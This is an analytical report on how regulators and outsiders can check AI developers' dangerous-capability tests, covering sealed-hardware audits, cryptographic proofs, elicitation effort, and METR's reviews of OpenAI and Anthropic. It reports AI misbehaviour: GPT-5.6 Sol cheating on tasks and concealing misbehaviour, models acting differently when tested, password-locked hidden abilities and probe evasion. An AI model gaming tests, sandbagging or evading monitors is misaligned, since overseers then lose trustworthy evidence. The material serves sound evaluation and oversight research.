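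A hash identifies a model but doesn't show that anybody tested it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add that link by running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Their procedure works roughly like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
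2. The sealed environment starts up and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software the environment has loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the hardware maker's public key. The developer then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts its test, so that only this environment can open them.
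4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall score. The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights.
5. The hardware signs a second attestation that ties the hashes of the model, the code and the data to the score. The environment publishes it in a public log.
6. After the release, customers can ask for a further attestation that the model answering them is the one that got that score.

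Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using a sealed environment that ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype wrote 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Moving from a GPU to an ordinary processor raised the cost about 22-fold, and the sealed environment raised it another 2.2-fold.

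The prototype also needed a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full-precision copy on a GPU scored 58.9%. The two runs differed in other ways too, but compression probably reduced the model's ability. A sealed test of a weakened copy could therefore produce an authentic score that is too low, which a developer might welcome if the test measures dangerous capabilities.

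Newer chips have removed most of the performance penalty of sealed hardware. In 2024, Nvidia's sealed mode worked on only one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights across several newer GPUs and lost about 1.5% of its speed on four and about 3% on eight. A badly configured system lost 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and other results are less favorable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users and a steady loss of throughput on a single older GPU. Even so, a large developer could now practically run its long hacking tests in sealed hardware.

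The seal's security is less certain. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the seal was secure. Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia had not designed its sealed mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that the chips had not had enough real-world testing. Cloud customers use this technology to protect their data from whoever operates the machine, but a developer that tests its own model may well be the operator. Few companies would tamper with chips to avoid a finding of danger, since the scandal would probably hurt them more than the finding. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

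### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It is a mathematical certificate that lets a checker confirm a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. For an evaluation, the statement is that a committed model gets a certain score on certain texts, and the hidden information is the model's weights. According to *NanoZK* (2026), which describes another such proof system, customers of a hosted model currently have only a contract to stop the company from swapping in a cheaper model or making up outputs.

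Earlier systems were designed to prove the whole training process, and one needed about 15 minutes for every training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues prove only the final model's score, so the proving time does not depend on how long the training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that the developer needs 41 to 59 seconds to produce the proof. At 13 billion weights, the developer needs 131 seconds. Checking the proof always takes less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes roughly two minutes per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about a day and a half.

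These figures are sums of separate measurements of the main types of calculation, run on synthetic numbers, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. A hacking evaluation would also involve much longer texts. One attempt of a million tokens would fill nearly 2,000 texts of 512 tokens, so proving it for the 13-billion-weight model would take about three days on one GPU. That estimate leaves out the fact that the model would have to read its earlier work as it went along, and proofs for longer texts take more computation. The proof also covers only the model's own calculations, so the simulated network it attacks and the software that decides whether it broke in would need some other guarantee.

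*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives up some certainty for speed. It checks a sample of the calculation and relies on statistical differences between models to detect a substituted model, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The paper also describes a version in which two competing servers do the same work and a checker can find out in a few rounds which one answered correctly.

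None of these methods shows that a test was worth running. If the engineer in the invented case had run the 40 tasks once each in a secure environment, the developer would still have a genuine certificate for its 5% figure. Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate covers only one specific property and does not guarantee that the model is safe.

Certificates also don't cover uncertified runs, so a developer could try ten setups privately and certify only the one with the lowest score. *PREP-Eval* (by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, a team with two members at the Commission's AI Office) proposes that testers register their evaluations beforehand. Registration would make it harder to change the plan after seeing a result, but the regulator would still need the developer's computing records to detect private runs.

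Fixing everything in advance also hinders good elicitation, because the six-week team keeps changing its prompts after each failure. Scher and Thiergart point out that an effective test may require training the model further or accessing its internals, which is hard in an environment that runs only code both sides have approved. They suggest that inspectors could instead work in a data center both sides trust. A compromise would be to let the testers experiment freely on practice tasks, then freeze their setup and certify a run on tasks they have never seen.

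### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation has no natural end point, because testers could always try another prompt, tool or training method. If the score stops rising as the token budget grows, the testers have got what they can from that setup, but a different one might do better. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have often brought out abilities that nobody knew a model had, sometimes long after its release.

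The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. For some tasks that models carry out on their own, differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions, according to research by the nonprofit METR that *Frontier Lag* cites. Careless elicitation can therefore produce results closer to those of an older, weaker model.

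Statisticians can say when to stop repeating a test with the same setup, but somebody still has to decide when to stop looking for a better setup. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a tester who stops after 50 tries will see no successes about 60% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a program that decides when further runs are no longer worth the money. If a model's success rate appears to be below 1%, the program treats its uncertainty as five times larger, so it keeps testing for longer.

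For misuse by criminals, testers can stop once they have tried harder than the attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart think this might be justifiable if testers get advantages that the public lacks, such as the helpful-only model and the ability to train it further, while customers have only monitored access. However, attackers can keep experimenting after the release, so their abilities can improve.

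There is no such reference point for a model that might do harm on its own. Testers would have to bring out nearly everything it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done that. Scher and Thiergart think that for advanced enough systems, it may be impossible to prove that testers have elicited enough of their capabilities.

So an enforcer has to rely on signs of effort. Software records some of these automatically, while others depend on what people write down.

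| Sign of effort | Where the record comes from | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per task | Run logs | Repeat a setup that has no chance of working |
| Tokens per try | Run logs, computing bills | Let the model carry on after it gets stuck |
| Tools and further training | Test code, training logs | Supply tools or training data that do not suit the task |
| Prompts and setups tried | Version history of the test code | Make trivial changes |
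| Failures found and fixed | Testers' notes, changes to the code | Fix minor faults and leave serious ones |
| Staff hours | Timesheets, calendars | Book other work to the evaluation |
| Expert time | Contracts, invoices, interviews | Hire experts and ignore their advice |

Developers would find it hardest to hide superficial testing from an outsider who reads the transcripts. If twelve attempts all stopped at the same broken tool, a log that only counts attempts would not show the problem, but someone reading the transcripts would quickly notice it. AISI's own tests produce thousands of transcripts, and its paper *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reports early results from studying them to check the tests.

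A developer can score well for its published description of its evaluation effort without any outsider seeing the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 75% for justifying its elicitation, because its framework lists several techniques and ties them to the attackers' resources. The assessors also wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers had and how much computing it used for further training.

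An outsider can also compare the time a developer spent on testing with the time competent testers need. METR drafted elicitation guidelines that it hoped a small, experienced team could carry out within a month. By that standard, a single afternoon looks indefensible and ten days looks short. METR also warned that its method is labor-intensive and can still give wrong results. Testers may underestimate a model's abilities if they overlook a weakness that is easy to fix, and overestimate them if they excuse a real failure.

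An outsider could also test how well a developer finds hidden abilities. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then checked which elicitation techniques could reveal it without the password. A regulator could give a developer's team ten models with planted abilities and count how many abilities it finds. If the team found nine, its sensitivity to planted abilities would be around 90%, though with so few models the true figure could be as low as 61%. An ability locked behind a password may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in training, so the figure would be a rough guide, but still an improvement for most regulators, who now have no such figure.

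### What a success proves and what a failure proves

An outsider can check a demonstrated capability without knowing how thorough the testers were. If the model captured the hidden text in a hacking task and the log is genuine, the model can do that task. An enforcer can rerun the successful attempt to confirm it. The enforcer still has to check that the model did not recall the answer from its training data and that the task is relevant to real attacks.

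A null result is worth only as much as the search behind it. The earlier examples used a general formula for the chance of a hazard that remains after a null result, with p as the chance before testing and s as the test's sensitivity:

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If the chance of the hazard before testing (p) is 20%, as in the earlier cost illustration, a null result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowers it to 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). A null result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.2 lowers it only to 16.7% (0.16 ÷ 0.96).

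Someone who reads only the developer's report doesn't know which of these tests the developer ran. If the tests seem equally likely, the average sensitivity is 0.55 and a null result leaves about a 10% chance of the hazard. Good records of the testers' effort would move the reader's estimate toward 2.4% if they pointed to the more sensitive test, or toward 16.7% if they pointed to the less sensitive one.

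Repeating a careless test is a poor substitute for running a careful one. If each test had an independent chance of finding the hazard, it would take more than ten tests with a sensitivity of 0.2 to give as much reassurance as one with a sensitivity of 0.9. It would usually take even more, because testers who use the same default settings miss the same things.

Even a perfectly recorded series of failures doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails a task in 50 independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who could try 20 times would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. At the roughly $10 that AISI paid for each of its longest runs, that would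 cost about $3,000 per task, which is affordable for one task but expensive for hundreds.

This arithmetic applies only to the setup the testers used. Models may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to state the assumptions that must hold for a null result to be reassuring. For a model that already exists, they list three: the testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous task either, and the testers brought out the model's abilities adequately. Developers would publish their assumptions and their reasons for believing them, leaving out anything that would give attackers ideas, and outside experts would review them.

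Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. This assumes that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for testers to notice them and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously, because there are no good methods for predicting which abilities will appear first, and a model may gain several at once.

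Under their proposal, development would stop if an evaluation found unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. They believe developers can't yet justify several of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would stop a lot of AI development. That would be the right result if they are correct about the risk, but few legislatures are likely to accept it. A weaker version that only required publication and review would still help an enforcer. In the invented case, the developer would have to state that a model unable to solve the 40 tasks could not help a real attacker. A security expert could challenge that statement without seeing the logs.

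*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar proposal, called a Validity Case. An institution that makes a claim about an AI system would have to support it with evidence, rely on it no further than that evidence allows, and give others a real chance to challenge and correct it. Completing a documentation checklist would not show that the evidence supports the claim. The proposal calls for independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to believe, and all three conditions apply to tests for dangerous capabilities.

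### What laws presume and what evaluators can verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioral tests, however careful, cannot verify some claims about a model. These tests look only at what a model does, including when testers try to provoke it into misbehaving. Seth and Sankarapu accept them for limits on bias, robustness against specified problems, the presence of a capability, and some narrow limits on capability. They do not accept them as proof that a model has no hidden objectives, that it does not deceive people, or that its potential for catastrophe is limited.

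Their reason is that a model hiding a property during a test leaves the same record as a model without it. In the arithmetic above, the test's sensitivity to such a model is close to zero, so a 20% chance that the model has the property would stay at about 20% after a null result, however long the testers worked. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reliably check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it, so a fragile claim can still be true.

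One paper defines the audit gap as the difference between the access to a model that a law's evidence implicitly requires and the access that outside evaluators actually get. It measures both on a five-step scale, which runs from seeing only a model's outputs, through reading its documentation and seeing some of its internals, to having its weights. The top step is called "state-embedded". The paper applied the scale to 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks and discussed seven in detail, none of which outsiders could fully check. It concluded that evaluators could close the gap for the EU's Article 55 with better access, but that the access needed for California's SB 53 did not exist at scale. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that breaks principles down into specific tests, came closest to relying only on evidence that evaluators can verify.

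Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings depend on judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They also rated evaluators' access based on voluntary arrangements from 2024 and 2025, so the EU rating does not reflect the access that the Commission can now demand. SB 53 requires a developer only to follow its own framework, not to prove that its model is harmless. This difference matters most when the public or a court treats compliance with such a law as evidence that the model is safe.

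Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to close part of the gap by looking inside the model. Evaluators could use linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that detect a property from the model's internal activity. In one study the paper cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators could also use activation patching, which changes parts of that activity to find which ones cause a behavior, and compare the model before and after its safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three analyses in sealed hardware, check the results against minimum scores fixed beforehand, and publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the developer's results.

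Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set of analyses is not yet feasible for the largest ones. They concede that the strongest objection to their plan is that internal evidence could be just as fragile. A probe can give a repeatable result without measuring what drives the model's behavior, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to demand less ambitious claims from developers.

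Thorough outside testing may well narrow the gap much more than this suggests. The laws mostly concern capabilities, and tests for hacking or weapons knowledge usually fall short because of weak elicitation, which access can fix. An outside team with the developer's logs, several weeks and access as deep as the Commission can demand could find much of what a shallow test missed. Suppose the developer's test has a sensitivity of 0.2 and the outside team would find 70% of the hazards that test missed. If neither finds a hazard, the chance that one exists is about 5.7% (0.048 ÷ 0.848), down from 16.7% after the developer's test alone. The outside team can achieve this without proving anything about the developer's effort.

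Deep access also seems to help evaluators find hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the training data. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that closer access improved elicitation when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, worked with OpenAI on tests for scheming. But they argue that better elicitation can't show that a hidden property is absent.

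Others reply that regulators rarely need that kind of proof. Aviation and medicine rely on evidence that failure is acceptably unlikely, and a safety case could provide the same for AI by combining tests with other arguments. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft and medical devices fail in fairly well-understood ways, within limits set by physics and chemistry, while advanced AI has no comparable known limits. They say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioral tests alone, or if evidence from inside models proved no better than well-designed behavioral tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones.

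## What outsiders have found in developers' own evaluations

Outsiders have looked closely at only a handful of developers' evaluations, nearly all of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies publish more than most competitors, so the known faults come mostly from the developers that disclose the most. SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for 826 Chinese models, so outsiders cannot assess any tests their developers ran.

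Most of the studies score the reports that developers publish. This is fairly easy, but readers can't tell from a score whether the work was lazy or the company described good work badly. A few reviewers have seen unpublished material, and even fewer have run their own tests.

### What published reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria include naming the exact version of the model tested, describing in detail how the developer elicited its capabilities, giving human experts' scores for comparison, and stating what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

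Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

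None of the three companies gave an example question, fully described how it elicited its model's capabilities, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion, so readers have little basis for judging the testers' effort or the conclusion.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would think of the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, hiding the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so this looks like an unintended weakness in the test.

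Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Comparing the model with experts gives a very different impression of the risk from comparing it with earlier models, and it required only scores that other people had already published.

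These findings are about reporting, and Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have decent reasons for secrecy. They looked at only three reports, from companies already among the most open, and thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, on how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Scores ranged from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' work averaged 2.64.

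That gap probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers searched for third-party papers by subject, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it was about bias. A developer's report has to cover every subject, and it scores 0 for each one it skips.

Some developers now report less about their evaluations than they used to. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Lack of know-how can't explain these declines. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One, speaking about environmental costs, said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics,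 or if regulation forces us".

Ten interviews is a small sample, and the study left out tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. It measured only whether developers reported something, not how good the work was. Still, the last remark is some evidence that a mandate would at least lead developers to run more evaluations.

### Reviews with access to unpublished material

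The most detailed reviews come from METR, which mostly tests how well AI models can act on their own. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To estimate the worst a criminal could do with it, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. METR (2025) reviewed this method but did not rerun it. OpenAI gave METR a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, and asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

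METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI adopted about half (nine by OpenAI's count, eight by METR's). OpenAI replaced a version of a biology test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on the new one. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test and, for one evaluation, published a plot of score against computing budget. OpenAI's first attempt at elicitation was therefore incomplete, but the company had asked for criticism early enough to act on it. It concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High", the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards.

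METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for "High", and OpenAI replied that it judges holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR could therefore check much of the effort behind the evaluation, but not whether the scores supported OpenAI's conclusion.

Anthropic gave METR more access. In 2025 it showed METR an unredacted draft of a report on sabotage risk, which METR (2025) reviewed, and in 2026 it did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. "Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that the public could not, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions for the second review.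 METR thought that publishing the five passages would not have told the public much.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and agreed or mostly agreed with Anthropic's assessment of each of the eight ways in which the model might cause a catastrophe. But it objected to the evidence. Opus 4.6 may notice when it is being tested and behave better, and Anthropic had not studied this in depth. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

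Unpublished material sometimes showed that a developer's work was better than its report suggested. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR thought the published description of the scan had a significant gap, then judged the gap minor after seeing further results. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had reviewed those by hand.

In another case, Anthropic privately told METR that there were problems with its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability. The mistake had made the model look more dangerous, so self-interest doesn't explain it. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

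### The survey of 16 employees

The weakest evidence METR found was in another Anthropic report, from February 2026, in which the company argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

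Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and opening that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic sent follow-up messages to the five employees who initially gave a higher answer, but not to the eleven whose answers pointed to low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

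Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue and prepared a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. An enforcer could prove this fault more easily than any other METR found, because the survey responses contradict the sentence. But correcting it only changes sixteen out of sixteen to fifteen out of sixteen. The missing answers below 50% matter much more to the conclusion, and a company could defend that design flaw as a matter of judgment.

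METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Similarly, Meta had drawn the right conclusion from its cyber tests, but the tests did not establish it.

The evidence that reassured METR doesn't yet exist when a developer decides whether to release a model, and it never exists for a model the company keeps for its own use. METR started this review on March 6, a month after the release, and delivered it on April 27. So these reviews are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6 were correct, but much weaker evidence that its evaluations would have caught a dangerous model.

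### METR's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published the results of its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting the model up for testing, and written answers to questions.

METR measures a "time horizon", which is roughly how long a software task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

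| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. Although METR is a capable team and had good access, it based that conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

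METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had already caught the model cheating and concealing misbehavior inside the company, and that OpenAI had told METR about the incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, at least while models misbehave this openly. If future models seemed much better behaved, METR would wonder whether they had learned to avoid detection, and it said that no ordinary test before release could settle the question.

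### The terms on which outsiders work

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside assessors to add evidence to its own extensive testing, spot what its staff have missed, and protect against "self-confirmation". For gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its method instead of repeating the work because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for such large experiments. It offers to pay all its assessors, sometimes with free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result.

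The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. Assessors must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and anything they learn from an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

METR reports that developers' power to restrict what it publishes has been fairly harmless in practice. For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, and METR disclosed the removal. METR changed no conclusions for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the research section while the two were piloting the process, but removed nothing. However, METR warns that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, and that readers should not treat its evaluation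 as "robust formal oversight".

This adds another selection effect, because readers see only the criticism that developers allowed and can't tell whether they blocked any. METR published enough criticism of Anthropic to suggest that Anthropic did not require a favorable review in exchange for access.

Developers can also not ask for an outside review. According to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but did not.

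### How much time and access outsiders get

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed public reports to see what access outside evaluators get. Evaluators usually get "black-box" access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds things like the probabilities the model assigns to each word or the ability to train it further, and companies have occasionally provided some of these. "White-box" access lets evaluators inspect and change everything inside the model, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting it for a closed commercial model.

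Time is short too. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists more examples, most of them from developers' and evaluators' own reports. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes:

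| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

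The list leaves out tests with no published duration. All of these models came out before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules.

Apollo Research received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. Apollo thought the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was probably more useful than reporting a null result from a rushed test, which readers might have found reassuring.

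Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build tools or rerun failures. The paper doesn't measure how many dangerous abilities short tests miss. It acknowledges that a longer window can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one released. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide grey-box access now without much security risk. They relied on public information, so companies may be giving some evaluators more access than the paper describes.

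When outside evaluators have only a short time with a model, their agreement with the developer's own tests is often worth little as a check. The developer's tests may still be thorough, since its staff may have worked with the model for months. Outside evaluations also cover only part of what a developer claims. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with non-public information mostly test a model's abilities and, increasingly, its tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. Few have examined whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a specific threat, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading company's safety culture.

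### Testing many versions and publishing one

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking that scores models by showing users two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

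Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They started asking questions after one of their own models seemed to appear in fewer contests than commercial rivals did.

Arena's operators rejected the findings, saying that every developer may test several versions before release and that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. They promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps developers to satisfy users' preferences, "that's a positive thing".

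They also disagreed about the size of the effect. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note disputing the paper, Singh and colleagues claimed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions, while simulations with 50 identical versions showed a gain about ten times smaller. A rough calculation supports the note. If the scores of identical versions differ only through luck in the voting, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high. After 2,000 votes the standard error is roughly 8 points on Arena's scale, so the gain is about 15 points. A gain of 100 would need a standard error of more than 50.

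But developers don't submit identical versions. If the 27 versions differ, the highest score partly reflects how well that version suits Arena's voters, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena first replied to the paper that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the main problem, because developers could still try dozens of versions and quietly drop the scores of those they didn't release.

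Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions, such as three at a time.

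Their study shows that large developers test many versions and publish selectively when the rules let them. It doesn't show that any of them has done this with a test for dangerous capabilities, where a developer would want to publish the lowest score. But selective reporting would work just as well there. Suppose the model in the invented case has a 30% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, so it should solve about 12, above the threshold of 10. By chance, it would solve fewer than 10 in about one run out of five. A developer that ran the whole test ten times and reported only the lowest score would have about an 89% chance of landing below the threshold without falsifying any number.

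## What outside auditors add

A legislature that distrusts the hypothetical developer's afternoon test could require the company to hire an outside auditor. The auditor has no product to launch, so it doesn't lose $100 million if it finds a danger. But it can still spend an afternoon on work that needs six weeks and sign the same letter. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to report good news, because the developer can hire someone else next year. The enforcer then has the same problem with the auditor that it had with the developer, unless the auditor's work is easier to check.

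### Four jobs for an auditor

How easily anyone can check an auditor's work depends on the job. One job is to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. According to *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the research group GovAI, such reviews can increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they cost money and can create security risks and damage the company's reputation. If the framework promises 12 tries per task and the logs show one, the reviewer should find the breach, and a second reviewer with the same logs can tell whether the first one missed it. If the framework is vague, neither reviewer has much to check.

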